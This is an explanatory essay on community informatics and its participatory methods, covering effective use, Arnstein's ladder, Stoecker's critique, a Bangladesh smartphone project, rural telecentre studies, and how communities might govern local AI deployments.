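# Community informatics and what its participatory approach offers to the governance of AI in communities

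## What community informatics is and what governing AI in a community involves

Community informatics is the research and practice of applying information and communication technology (ICT) to goals that communities set themselves. ICT means computers, networks, phones and the services that run on them. Michael Gurstein, a Canadian researcher who did much to define the field, wanted it to serve people whom technology had left out, including the poor, the elderly and people in remote places. Gurstein (2007) listed its aims as local economic development, social justice and political empowerment.

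AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and practices through which people decide whether to build or use an AI system, how to monitor it and when to stop it. National governments and AI companies make some of these decisions, while city councils, villages and Indigenous nations make others. Community informatics is relevant to the local decisions because its practitioners have spent decades working on a similar problem, in which an outside organization introduces a technology and local people have to live with the results.

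### From public terminals to a research network

The field grew out of community networks, computer systems that local groups ran for the public in one area, usually free of charge. According to Schuler's encyclopedia article *Community Networks*, the first was Community Memory in Berkeley, California, which Efrem Lipkin, Lee Felsenstein and Ken Colstad started in the mid-1970s. They put terminals only in public places such as libraries and laundromats, and nobody could dial in by modem. Reading was free, posting an opinion cost 25 cents and opening a new forum cost a dollar. Users supplied all the content. In a leaflet for local groups, the Community Memory Project described its terminals as computerised bulletin boards that would "help the community organize itself".

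The largest network was probably the Cleveland Free-Net. It grew out of a free medical question-and-answer service that Thomas Grundner and colleagues at a university medical school started in 1984, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Freenet*. The wider system opened in 1986, and lawyers and car mechanics joined the doctors in answering questions. It had more than 35,000 registered users and 10,000 log-ins a day. It closed in 1999. In Montana, Frank Odasz began linking one- and two-room schoolhouses in 1988. In 1989 the city of Santa Monica opened a network on which residents could talk to officials and to each other.

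By the mid-1990s there were hundreds of such projects. In *I Still Think We Had it (Almost) Right*, Schuler (2023) recalled listing 78 networks in the United States and 33 elsewhere for a 1996 book, while other researchers had counted nearly 300 in operation and nearly 200 more on the way. Few found steady funding. Companies began to give away e-mail and web space, and most of the networks closed or faded. Schuler, who helped launch Seattle's network, mostly blames corporate spending, but he also blames the organisers, himself included, for building too few ties with local institutions and failing to win government support. He adds that the networks would have closed almost at once if internet access had been their only purpose. This is one organiser's recollection, not a study of why networks failed, but his remark about access matches what became the field's central argument.

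Academics had meanwhile begun to organise around the practice. Gurstein edited a volume of papers called *Community Informatics* in 2000. A colloquium followed in Prato, Italy, in September 2003, and the Community Informatics Research Network, which was still forming, held its first conference in late 2004, as Markazi, Hossain and colleagues recount in *A Community Informatics Research Network Vision Statement*. *The Journal of Community Informatics* published its first issue on 1 October 2004 and was still publishing in February 2026.

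The field has never treated adoption as the only good outcome. Markazi and colleagues wrote their statement in 2023 and 2024, after a conference that included a session on AI. They list among the field's standing questions how researchers can help communities "co-define, resist, and/or situate" a technology. In *Critical Questions for Community Informatics in Practice from an Ethical Perspective*, Wolske and Rhinesmith (2016) accept non-use as appropriate when a technology would conflict with people's values and goals, and they ask for measures of success that do not depend on adoption. A project can therefore legitimately end in refusal, a community's decision that nobody should use or build a technology.

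### Effective use

In the early 2000s, governments and development agencies often discussed the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to ICT. It was a leading theme in preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society, which the United Nations held in December 2003. Gurstein argued in *Effective use* (2003) that the organisers were focusing on the wrong problem.

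He began with definitions. The ones he collected, from the US government, the OECD and others, nearly all turned on access, and they left open what anyone would do with it. He then looked at who gains when a government pays for access. Telephone companies and internet providers gain customers, online shops gain a larger market, and public agencies save on printing and distribution. Canada's Community Access Program, which had set up or begun some 8,800 public sites since 1995, listed the promotion of e-commerce among its goals. (It also listed literacy, online learning and community-based infrastructure, so the example supports Gurstein's suspicion only in part.)

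A person who has only a connection can download, watch and buy, while companies and governments use the same technology to make things, sell them and run organisations. This difference is central to Gurstein's argument. He thought it did more than the lack of a connection to separate those who gained from those who fell behind, and a policy of universal access does not change it. He agreed that little is possible without access, but he expected that once some minimum of infrastructure existed, people with something useful to do online would find their own way to a connection. This claim is optimistic, and he supported it only with general experience.

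He proposed effective use as the goal, meaning that people have both the capacity and the chance to make ICT serve "the accomplishment of self or collaboratively identified goals". To describe what this requires, he adapted the "access rainbow", a model that Andrew Clement and Leslie Shade published in 1998, with technical layers at the bottom and social ones above. He illustrated the adapted model's seven elements with an imagined e-health service for a remote area.

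| Element | What people need | In the e-health example |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage | A network with enough capacity and reliability for the task | Designers fit the service to the connection that the area already has |
| Devices | Equipment that suits the use | Alerts to handheld computers are pointless where few people own one, and long treatment instructions call for a printer |
| Tools and supports | Software, databases and physical aids | A service that relies on body temperature fails where nobody has a thermometer |
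| Content | Trustworthy material in a language and at a reading level that people can use | The advice reflects local terms and units, and local heat, humidity and altitude |
| Service provision | Organisations and staff who tie the technology into local life | The advice does not assume a stocked pharmacy if there is none for hundreds of kilometres |
| Social facilitation | Training, local leadership and someone to get the work going | The project builds up the local health workers on whom it depends |
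| Governance | Money, law and policy that let the use continue | Health funders pay for remote care, and the rules deal with liability |

An access programme covers the first two rows and perhaps some of the third. Gurstein was especially firm that the last row, finance and regulation, should be in place from the beginning. Access programmes tended to leave it for later, under the name of sustainability. His illustration is loosely based on a 1999 paper he wrote with Bruce Dienes on health care in rural Africa. It does not test whether projects with all seven elements do better than projects without them.

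Two colleagues who commented on the article objected that access alone is a source of power, because it lets people explore and invent for themselves. They said a programme built around effective use could confine people to uses someone had planned. One of the two had experience of Russia before perestroika. Gurstein printed the objection in a note, called it important and did not rebut it.

How much force it has depends on who decides which uses count. Gurstein argued that the end users and the local community should decide, through participatory design or participatory action research. In participatory design, designers and the people affected shape a technology together. In participatory action research, those people also help to set the questions and act on the results. But he accepted that many communities do not know what the technology could do for them, and that someone may first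 have to stimulate local demand. That person, often an outsider, will have considerable influence over what the community comes to want.

### Community and constituency

Leaving decisions to "the community" only works if people can say who that is. In *What If?*, Stoecker (2014) complained that the word now covers so much, from workplaces and cities to interest groups and the whole world, that it no longer means anything. He replaced it with two terms, constituency and community. A constituency is "a bunch of people who have important life experience in common", such as poverty or a disability. They may never have met. A community is a local group whose members deal with one another in many different ways and thereby sustain the group and each other.

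His example is a soup kitchen. The people who eat there are a constituency but not yet a community, and the agency that runs the kitchen is neither. A university that partners with the agency is working with a service provider, and its students learn what it is like to serve poor people rather than what it is like to be poor. Wolske and Rhinesmith adopted both definitions in the ethical questions they drafted for the field after three years of workshops. Others use the term "community" more loosely. *Welcome to the Journal of Community Informatics* (Gurstein, 2004), for example, deliberately left open whether online groups count as communities.

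The distinction matters in practice when someone claims to speak for a community. Suppose a city wants to score welfare applications with an algorithm and invites a neighbourhood association to comment. The association may be a real community with an elected chair, yet have few members who have ever applied for welfare. The applicants are a constituency scattered across the city, and they have no chair and hold no meetings. A charity that advises them knows their problems well, but they did not choose its director and cannot vote the director out. All of these groups can contribute, but only an organisation that answers to the applicants can accept or reject the system on their behalf, and often no such organisation exists until somebody helps build one.

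Power inside a community is a separate difficulty. In the same editorial, Gurstein recalled a young academic from a European ethnic minority who objected to the whole enterprise after a talk. The local majority discriminated against the man's people, and he did not want it to gain new tools. Gurstein replied that the technology could strengthen the minority just as well, but admitted that the question had stayed with him. The objection applies with more force to AI systems used to monitor or rank people, since a local majority may be content to have its neighbours watched.

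### Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of how much power participants have comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power to people excluded from politics and the economy, and ranked eight kinds of participation.

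The two lowest rungs are manipulation and therapy, neither of which she regarded as participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on advisory bodies to win their support. She described neighbourhood councils whose members signed a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year, unaware that the centre would only refer residents to the same agencies across town. In therapy, officials treat the residents as the problem. After a baby in Pennsylvania died because a hospital doctor had sent it home, the father complained to the local antipoverty board. The board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

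Arnstein called the next group tokenism. Informing runs one way, from officials to residents. In consultation, officials collect opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings but can ignore them. Placation puts a few hand-picked residents on a board where others hold the majority. Arnstein noted that if those residents do not answer to a constituency, the rest of the board can easily outvote and outmanoeuvre them.

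Residents first gain power at the level of partnership, where they can negotiate trade-offs with officials. Under delegated power they hold most of the decision-making seats, and under citizen control they run the programme themselves. Arnstein judged that the vast majority of Model Cities programmes had got no further than placation.

She acknowledged that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and that describing real programmes might take 150 rungs with blurred edges between them. She also noted that the ladder omits the obstacles to climbing it, such as racism and paternalism among officials, and the difficulty of organising a representative group among people who have good reason to be distrustful.

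Another limit, which one of her examples shows, is that a low rung does not prove that people had no effect. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who were overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. The residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else in the neighbourhood did. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents changed the plan through consultation, but they would have had no way to insist if the planners had disagreed. That would have required binding participation, in which the decision depends, legally or in practice, on what people say.

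Researchers who apply the ladder to AI mostly find participation at the level of consultation or below. *The Right to AI* (2025) places usual practice at informing or, at best, consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) classes user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they give nobody an enforceable right of influence. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites Delgado and colleagues' 2023 survey of more than 80 papers, in which most projects used communities as informants without giving them decision-making power.

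The results in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) look more encouraging. Among 131 participatory AI projects around the world, community-led work, co-design and governance roles are the dominant forms of participation. The two findings are compatible, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and searched mainly in English and German. The collection is good evidence of what participation in AI looks like where it exists, but not of how common it is.

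### What there is to govern

Mushkani defines an AI system as one that uses machine learning or related statistical methods to automate, support or structure decisions. A community that wants to govern such a system faces several decisions about it, and having a say in one does not give the community a say in the others.

The earliest decision is whether to adopt the system at all. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a supplier can publish every variable in its model without settling this question. People still have to choose whether to use the system, how far to use it, and which decisions it should not be used for. They also need to decide its purpose separately, because a score that ranks families for extra help can also rank them for investigation, with no change to the software.

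The next decisions, about data and design, are which records the system learns from, which errors matter most, and who may reuse the data afterwards. Here Indigenous peoples claim data sovereignty, the right to govern data about their members, knowledge and lands. In Mushkani's collection, people most often take part when a project formulates its problem, evaluates results or sets up governance, and less often while it develops or trains the model. This could be because developers guard the technical stages or because communities have better uses for their time, but the counts alone do not show which. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) approaches the same stages through social choice theory, the formal study of how a group turns individual preferences into a joint decision. It identifies points in AI development where collective control is feasible, but does not propose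 or test procedures for exercising it.

Someone has to monitor an AI system once it is running, and monitoring achieves little without the power to change or stop the system. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends paid community steering bodies for high-risk systems, with authority over what evaluators test first and the thresholds a system must meet before deployment. Contracts, procurement rules or regulation would give these bodies a legal basis. *Participatory AI* (2025) goes further and calls for communities to own the AI tools that shape their civic life and be able to revise or refuse them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* gives a test that is simpler to apply, which is whether the risks that participants raised led anyone to modify the design, suspend the deployment or end it.

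Pandey and Saxena give a reason to doubt that rules alone will put these recommendations into practice. They analysed 22 public documents about three AI deployments by American public agencies. An agency has to record participation to show that it took place, and it does so in attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports. A demand not to deploy the system does not fit these formats as a request for a better privacy notice does, so it tends to drop out of the record. They argue that a legal duty to consult does not solve this, because the agency must document its compliance in the same way. Public documents can support a claim about official records, but they cannot reveal what officials privately took from the meetings. The three cases were also picked for contrast, so the study does not establish how often this happens. Still, it is a good reason to check what residents asked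 for against what the agency did, rather than rely on the agency's own account of its consultation.

Anyone comparing how communities deal with technology, whether a village internet centre or a police camera network, needs the same facts about each case and can gather them by asking five questions.

1. Who set the problem? If an agency or a supplier has already defined it, residents can only comment on the solution. Denver's planners had a solution ready for a problem that the residents saw differently.

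2. At what stage did people come in? They may arrive before the decision to adopt, during design, or after the system is already running, when changes cost more and officials have a commitment to defend.

3. Could they refuse? This means asking whether a "no" would have stopped the project, by law or in practice, and whether the people entitled to say it answered to those whom the system affected.

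4. Who owned the technology and the data, and who paid for participation? Owners can usually change the terms later. Unpaid participation also has a cost, as a woman whom Arnstein quotes had noticed: the surveyor earned $3 an hour for asking questions, and her own washing did not get done that day.

5. What changed, and did it last? A project can alter a design, a budget or a law, or alter nothing. It can also succeed for years and then run out of money or volunteers, as most of the community networks did.

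## How community informatics projects are done, and what the field doubts about itself

Practitioners of community informatics try to choose the technology last. William McIver Jr., a computer scientist, set out this order of work in a 2006 conference paper, which Rhinesmith revived in *Community informatics and artificial intelligence* (2023). Organisers first study the community where people might use the technology. They then develop a sustainable model of the social and technical system around it, suited to the place. Finally, they use what they have learned to select a technology.

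The study of the community should establish who lives there, what they want to do and what stops them. The model should cover who will run the system, train people, pay the bills and make repairs, including after outside funding ends. The last step is to choose a technology, and the choice may be an old technology or none. The Communication Initiative, an organisation that promotes communication for development, summarises a similar method that also starts with the community and the resources people build up through trust and local networks.

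### Smartphones in rural Bangladesh

A project that ran from 2015 to 2019 shows what the steps can look like, although *ICT Use, Collective Agency and Community Transformation in Rural Bangladesh* (Anwar and Stillman, 2026) describes it using a different framework. An international charity, three Bangladeshi organisations and researchers from an Australian university designed the project together to help women farmers.

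The women had poor access to markets and little information about farming methods. Custom often kept them from speaking to officials or agricultural advisers. If a household had a phone, a husband or another male relative usually supervised its use.

The partners built a system around these conditions. Local organisations that the villagers already trusted distributed the phones, and the project trained the women to use them. A call centre answered questions about crops and animals. A telecommunications company helped produce text messages and apps, which the partners adapted to each area and updated for the season and new pests. Women farmers contributed to this material along with experts and government advisers.

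The technology was a smartphone with a little credit. Each woman owned hers and kept it after the project ended, which mattered in households where men had controlled the phone.

In the final year, a researcher interviewed 40 of the women and held two group discussions with 12 women each. One woman had rung the call centre about a neighbour's sick cow. Another had learned that her daughter-in-law could claim a maternity allowance and had contacted the local council about it. Several said their families now asked for their advice. Others had lost money to callers who told them they had won a lottery.

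These vivid accounts cannot show how much difference the project made. The interviewer was affiliated with the charity that helped run it, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Phones were also spreading quickly without any project, and by the end of 2019 Bangladesh had more mobile subscriptions than people. The women had a say in the content, but the partner organisations had chosen the problem. Those organisations had set out to run a digital inclusion project, so the solution was always likely to involve some kind of device.

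### Where the methods come from

Participatory design began in Scandinavian labour politics. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with Kristen Nygaard, co-inventor of the programming language Simula, to find out how new computer systems in factories would affect its members' jobs. The researchers first planned to write reports, but then decided to count as results only what the union and its local branches did with the knowledge. Norwegian unions later negotiated agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and a say in their introduction.

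Swedish and Danish projects followed. In the 1980s the Nordic graphic workers' unions joined researchers in the UTOPIA project to design tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers tried rough mock-ups and could object to a design before anyone programmed it.

The unions had leverage in the design process that most community groups lack, because they could bargain or strike if an employer ignored them. Residents at a design workshop run by a city or a charity may use the same mock-ups and have no leverage. The method can improve a design in either setting, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to stop one.

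Participatory action research has a different history. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term "action research" in the 1940s for a cycle in which people plan a change, carry it out and check what happened before planning again. In the 1970s, researchers in Colombia and elsewhere gave the people they studied a part in running that cycle. Among them was the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda, who worked with peasant organisations.

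In the United States, the Afya project aimed to improve Black women's access to health information and services. *Scenarios in the Afya project as a participatory action research (PAR) tool* (Mehra, Bishop and colleagues, 2002) describes a partnership with SisterNet, a local grassroots group of Black women. SisterNet recruited women to help collect data as community action researchers. The project also used scenarios, descriptions of how someone might look for and use information, to study needs and think about designs.

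Asset-based development, which American community organisers took up in the 1990s, starts with residents' skills, their associations and local institutions such as schools and libraries. It corrects for needs surveys that ask only what is wrong with a neighbourhood and so produce a list of deficiencies for outsiders to fix. At Camfield Estates, a mostly African-American housing development in Boston, a project with MIT offered every family a computer, a fast connection and courses. Residents also helped to design a website to connect them with one another and with local groups and businesses. But residents' skills cannot replace missing services such as a clinic.

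The fourth method is to find out what information people need before discussing technology. Stoecker, in *Is Community Informatics good for communities?* (2005), describes trying this with non-profit organisations in Toledo, Ohio. He and his colleagues asked about research and data and left out computers almost entirely. Many of the groups lacked information that nobody had collected. Equipment could not supply it, so they needed money for original research. A city that wants software to predict which tenants will face eviction could have the same problem if it has no reliable eviction records, and buying a model would not solve it.

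### Stoecker's critique

When Stoecker wrote the article, he had been doing this kind of work for nearly ten years and had helped to build CATNeT, a community technology network in Toledo, but he was uneasy about the field. A community organiser has many tools and sometimes uses a computer, but in community informatics, he complained, "the answers always have to do with computers".

He also found the field weak as scholarship, with no agreed questions and no body of theory. Researchers wrote about one computing centre at a time, often by telling stories, and had missed the chance to compare them. So nobody could say whether the projects helped communities. There was evidence that individuals benefited, but they might have done just as well without a project. Funders had noticed the lack of proof, and he thought this was already costing the field money.

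Stoecker then asked who did benefit. Public computer centres mostly trained people for low-paid work, which in his view helped employers more than neighbourhoods. Academics got publications and travel. Community workers spent their time on databases that gave funders information about clients. He called the part about elites the most cynical analysis, and he supported it thinly, with a handful of earlier reports and his own experience, which is much the kind of evidence he criticised. His complaint about missing comparisons is more damaging and does not depend on any of this.

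Stoecker answered his own critique with what he called an empowerment model. Community informatics would stop running its own projects and instead support community development, alongside housing, small business and family services. Residents would study their community and choose an issue to work on. They would then list what they needed to know to diagnose the problem, decide what to do, do it and judge the result. They would consider technology only after that, and Stoecker included good walking shoes among the options. His process could easily end without selecting a technology, unlike McIver's, which has that as its last step.

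He also wanted residents to train one another, an idea he took from popular education, the tradition of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and the Highlander center in the United States. The aim was a community strong enough to negotiate with companies and governments to its own advantage.

He thought the hard part was getting people involved. Organisers often said that residents were not interested, but he blamed organisers who did not know how to run a meeting or recruit for one. In his view, anyone who could not involve 100 people in a project probably needed training. This is too harsh as a general rule, since people with two jobs or small children may stay away from a well-run meeting. It is still a useful challenge to any agency that reports low attendance as a sign of consent.

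Stoecker proposed the model but did not test it. In support, he mainly cites the experience of CATNeT, where he thought the relationships people formed while setting up the centres had mattered more than the centres.

### Later answers on theory, evidence and ethics

Stillman and Denison, in *Capability Approach and Community Informatics* (2014), answered the complaint about theory by adopting the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Sen had argued that development should be judged by what people are able to do and be, and that resources alone are a poor guide to this. Whether a woman can do anything with a phone, for example, depends on her literacy, the network and her family's attitude. Sen's approach is close to Gurstein's effective use but has a fuller moral theory behind it. Anwar and Stillman later extended it from individuals to families and villages, because the women in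 Bangladesh used their phones so often on behalf of other people. The theory helps researchers decide what to look for, but it does not supply the comparisons that Stoecker found missing.

The field has found it harder to improve its evidence. *Understanding the value of a digital equity researcher practitioner collaboration* recommends that researchers and community organisations jointly design the measures they use to judge digital equity work. People would then measure results that matter to them, but if every town designs its own measures, towns become harder to compare.

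Stoecker had also complained that the field had no code of ethics for practice. Wolske and Rhinesmith responded in 2016 with about two dozen sets of questions, which participants at the network's conferences had helped to draft on sticky notes and in small groups. Many are practical. Who owns the data and the finished work? Can participants choose how long they stay involved? Has anyone scheduled a time to compare the expected harms with the actual ones and renegotiate? What happens if the funder's timetable leaves too little time for people to get to know each other? The questions about harm also cover people far outside the neighbourhood, including miners, factory workers and people who handle electronic waste.

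Their view that not using a technology can be right leads to some of the most difficult questions. They ask what sceptics and traditionalists might know that enthusiasts do not, and what practitioners should do when a constituency decides that a technology is against its interests but the practitioners' employers and funders expect them to deliver it. A university researcher with a grant to install sensors would face this conflict if the residents voted against sensors. Raising these questions does not resolve the conflict, but it gives the researcher a reason to ask the funder, before accepting the grant, to treat a refusal as a legitimate result.

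Wolske and Rhinesmith doubted whether researchers could follow such guidance inside a university, given what universities reward. They also saw a problem in two white American academics publishing it. Nobody has to answer the questions, so their effect depends on practitioners being willing to be embarrassed by the answers, or on funders requiring them to answer.

### Power and conflict

Several researchers have argued that the field avoided the question of who gets to decide, which a tidier method does not settle. Eubanks, in *Trapped in the Digital Divide* (2007), drew on a five-year participatory project with women on low incomes in upstate New York. She criticised what she called the distributive paradigm, the habit of treating inequality as a lack of technology that fairer distribution would fix. The women already dealt with ICT every day and were ambivalent about it for reasons she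 considered good, so giving them more of it would not have answered their objections.

In *Power, Communities, and Community Informatics* (2013), Arnold and Stillman examined the abstracts of 49 case studies submitted to the field's 2009 conference on empowerment. In 40 of them, supplying ICT was central to the plan for empowering people. They called this a deficit model, which assumes that a community lacks something and will help itself once it has it, so no one needs to ask who holds power over the community or why.

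Only three of the studies dealt directly with coercion, which Arnold and Stillman found puzzling in a field that works with information systems. For example, a database with two boxes for sex forces everyone into one of them, with no way to give another answer. Arnold and Stillman also noticed that 14 studies treated the power to act as belonging to individuals, while 11 treated it as belonging to a community. The difference matters because a person who gains new skills may use them to move away, so the community may not benefit.

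The two researchers coded the abstracts by hand and had to interpret many of them, though at the conference they invited the authors to correct mistakes. The figures cover only papers from one conference that mentioned power. They are good evidence of what the field's members were thinking about in 2009 but weak evidence of their views now.

Arnold and Stillman warn that where power is unequal and good faith is missing, an invitation to speak may only help to legitimise a decision that harms the people invited. This is close to what Arnstein called manipulation. Arnold and Stillman think communities need a way to tell such an invitation from a sincere one.

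Conflict within a community raises a different problem, as the Bangladesh project shows. Some villagers condemned women's use of Facebook as improper, and others had predicted that phones would lead women astray. Some women kept photographs of themselves and their daughters offline because relatives disapproved. If the partners had asked each village for consent before handing out phones, the most influential men might well have refused, and the women who later valued their phones would never have had them.

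A community's right to refuse a technology can therefore give some members power over others. The case for a collective decision depends on what the technology does. A woman's phone is mainly her own affair, and a neighbour who dislikes it loses little. A camera network watches everybody, including people who voted against it, so the case is much stronger. Wolske and Rhinesmith recognise that power relations exist inside communities as well as between them, and they suggest treating disagreement as a resource for building community. That may work for a website, but it offers little help to a minority that expects its neighbours to vote for the cameras.

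### What the field has written about AI

Much of the field's writing on AI is about what researchers ought to study. Rhinesmith, who co-edits *The Journal of Community Informatics*, wrote a two-page editorial in December 2023 to start the discussion. The newspaper columnist John Naughton had just proposed three questions about AI's long-term impact: whether it will extend human abilities, whether the world can sustain its demand for resources and whether it makes economic sense. Rhinesmith hoped the journal would add to these the role of communities in shaping that impact. He recommended McIver's steps as a way to begin, and left open whether a community should use AI at all.

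He also repeated McIver's more ambitious demand. Democratic and consensual procedures are only the baseline, and communities must also be able to "develop their own productive forces" so that they can control how technology is made and respond to its threats. This is hard to achieve with AI, since few communities could train a large language model from scratch. Some can keep hold of their data or adapt someone else's model, but it is not clear how much of this McIver would have counted as control.

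Gomez, in *Reflecting on Two Decades of Community Informatics* (2024), was much gloomier. After about 25 years in the field, he concluded that its potential "appears unfulfilled". He and his colleagues had expected an open internet that would help communities organise, but had not foreseen the dominance of large companies, insecure gig work, mass surveillance or the scale of false information. He had three further worries about AI: automated decisions that replace human judgement in communities, personalised services that depend on collecting personal data, and algorithms that show people more of what they already believe.

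His verdict is a personal reflection, and he presents no data for it. The digital world has clearly not turned out as the field hoped, but that does not show that the field's projects failed locally, and he conflates the two. A village health service could have worked well while a few companies took over the web. Finding out whether the projects worked would take the comparative studies that Stoecker had asked for almost 20 years earlier. Gomez's proposals include audits, transparent algorithms, fact-checking and community involvement in design. Most of them would fit into any programme for responsible AI, and he says little about how a community would make a company or a government adopt them.

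In the network's vision statement, Markazi and colleagues admitted that the network had sometimes fallen short of its ideals. They put communities' information needs ahead of particular technologies, much as Stoecker had wanted. The vision, mission, values and strategies they published do not mention AI.

Findings began to appear in the journal's February 2026 issue, where one of the four items is about AI. For *AI-Enabled Digital Literacy Support*, Kim, Sim and colleagues interviewed 22 people in Maryland who had used libraries, schools or community centres for help with technology. All of them had also tried AI tools, many after staff introduced them to the tools. They liked getting an answer at any hour without bothering anyone, and a few valued help in their own language. Their trust in AI was very high. One put it at 99 per cent, and another believed the information had been "tested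 and certified". Hardly anyone mentioned a risk, and some were glad for AI to collect their data because they thought it would then understand them better.

Twenty of the 22 interviewees were men, nobody was over 44 and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, which is unusual for a study of digital literacy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these are not the people who most often need such help, so the interviews are not evidence of what an older or poorer group would say. The interviews also date from December 2024 and concern tools that companies have since replaced. The project was also not participatory, because the researchers chose the questions.

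The study raises a problem for letting communities decide about AI, because people who see no risks will probably agree to a system they might reject if they knew more. Someone has to explain the risks first, and whoever does will influence the decision, just as the outsiders who stimulated demand for the internet did. The field's best answer so far is popular education, which Kim and colleagues did not try, and in which residents investigate a system for themselves and teach each other.

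More evidence may be coming. In February 2026 the journal issued a *Call for Papers* on how rural communities use AI, reject it or limit its risks. Suggested topics include farmers' ownership of the data their machinery collects, AI systems designed with rural practitioners, and local campaigns to keep out data centres. The editors also want someone to rework the access rainbow for large language models. Full papers were due on 15 October 2026, and the journal plans to publish them in spring 2027.

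## Telecentres and digital inclusion programmes

Researchers have gathered some of the comparative evidence that Stoecker found missing, and much of it concerns telecentres. A telecentre is a public place where people share computers and an internet connection, usually with an operator who can help them. It might be a room in a school or a village shop. *Rethinking Telecentre Sustainability*, an article in the field's own journal, notes that people also use telecentres to meet, exchange ideas and make contacts.

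Governments and development agencies paid for telecentres because most people in poor and rural areas had no computer, while information about jobs, prices and public services was moving online. One shared machine could serve a whole village. Many funders also expected customers' fees to support the centres eventually, after a grant had covered the start.

### The kiosks in Tamil Nadu

The Sustainable Access in Rural India (SARI) project tested that expectation. It began in November 2001 around Melur, in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The university researchers who helped plan it wanted to show that internet services could sustain themselves in poor villages and would lead to social and economic development. This aim came more from the planners than from the villagers, who took part as kiosk owners, operators and customers.

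A company called n-Logue supported the kiosks. *Internet Kiosks in Rural India* (Kendall and Singh, 2006) describes its business as a franchise of more than 1,000 village kiosks. Local people owned the kiosks and sold services to their neighbours, and the franchise gave limited help with infrastructure. Within SARI, some kiosks were private businesses and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) ran the others.

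By June 2004 there were 77 kiosks. In *Social Impact and Diffusion of Telecenter Use*, Kumar and Best surveyed the users and found that they were mostly young, male and better off. Only about 5 per cent of village households used a kiosk, although the kiosks had been open for well over a year. Villagers were in a sense free to refuse, but the low figure does not show whether people objected to the kiosks, could not afford them or saw no reason to go.

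The same two researchers followed the kiosks' later history in *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters* (2008). Of 36 private kiosks that opened between 2001 and 2004, 32 had closed by May 2005, while most of the 42 NGO-run kiosks were still open. The 32 private kiosks must have closed within three and a half years of opening, because the project was no older than that. Kumar and Best give slightly different figures for July 2005, with 29 of 35 private kiosks closed, but on either count more than four in five had failed.

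Of the operators Best and Kumar interviewed, 85 per cent blamed money for the closures, but this explains little, since almost any small business that closes has run out of money. The study also found that kiosks with a trained owner or operator lasted longer, and that satisfaction with the supplier, n-Logue, explained a kiosk's lifespan better than the other factors in the analysis. Both findings are correlations, and failing kiosks could account for part of the second, since an owner who is losing money will probably be annoyed with the supplier. Still, poor support plausibly closed some kiosks, because an internet kiosk has little to sell while its connection is down.

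The kiosks also lost their government services early on. According to eGov, an Indian trade magazine, villagers were enthusiastic about these services, which began in November 2001. They had ended by December 2002, though some private services continued. Kiosk owners could do nothing about this, because only government offices could supply the government services. India nevertheless went on to plan about 100,000 telecentres, one for every six villages, and policymakers again expected income from government services to keep the operators in business.

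NGOs may run better telecentres than shopkeepers do, but SARI does not establish this. An NGO can run a kiosk at a loss for as long as its donors are willing, while a private owner has to stop much sooner, so a kiosk may be open only because somebody is still paying for it.

### Public access in eight countries

The Global Impact Study gives a much more favourable picture. Researchers at the University of Washington ran it from 2007 to 2012, with funding from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Gates Foundation. *Connecting people for development* (Sey, Coward and colleagues, 2013) summarises the results.

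The study covered Bangladesh, Botswana, Brazil, Chile, Ghana, Lithuania, the Philippines and South Africa. It included libraries and commercial internet cafés as well as telecentres, and most of the places where people went online were commercial. The researchers inventoried these venues in six countries, ran national surveys of operators, users and non-users in five, and did case studies in all eight.

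| What people reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who came mainly because they had no other access to a computer or the internet | 48% |
| Users who said the venue was the most important place for developing their internet skills | 50% |
| Users who said the same of their computer skills | 40% |
| Users who saw a benefit in education, or in communication and leisure | Over 80% |
| Users who saw a benefit to their income | Between 25% and 40% |
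| Users who saw a harm, mostly to their time or money | Between 10% and 20% |
| Non-users who had benefited because a relative or friend used a venue | 68% |

In Chile, both users and non-users said they would give about $49 to keep libraries open, compared with $16 for telecentres and $7 for internet cafés. Sey and colleagues recommended that governments consider existing places, especially libraries, before building anything new. Chile was the only country they surveyed where libraries were already widely used for public internet access.

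As in Tamil Nadu, most users were young and male, and they tended to live in cities and to be neither rich nor poor. The people donors most wanted to reach were therefore a minority of users, but Sey and colleagues found that their experiences were mostly as good as anyone else's.

The researchers could not tell whether users were right to believe that they had achieved their goals, and they say only that public access contributes to results such as finding a job, not that it causes them. They also struggled to get reliable figures for the venues' running costs, so their evidence is much better on what users valued than on whether the money was well spent.

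### Why closures and surveys disagree

A survey of users covers only venues that are still open. If the researchers had visited Melur in mid-2005, they could not have interviewed anyone at the private kiosks that had closed, and the people at the remaining ones would probably have been fairly content. A count of closures includes the failures but omits what people gained before the kiosks closed. Someone who learned to use a computer in 2002 still had the skill in 2005. Best and Kumar themselves credit SARI with real, though localised, social and economic benefits.

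The two approaches also use different denominators. Suppose 80 per cent of the users in a village benefit, but only 5 per cent of households use the kiosk. A survey of users will show an 80 per cent success rate, although only 4 per cent of households will have benefited directly. The Global Impact Study partly corrects for this because its researchers also questioned non-users, many of whom had benefited through other people, although less often than users had.

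A closure can even be a good sign, if people have stopped coming because they now have internet access at home. About three-quarters of former users in the Global Impact Study had stopped going after they got their own computer and connection, and in Lithuania home internet access was putting internet cafés out of business. This is unlikely to explain the closures around Melur, where few households would have had a connection by 2005.

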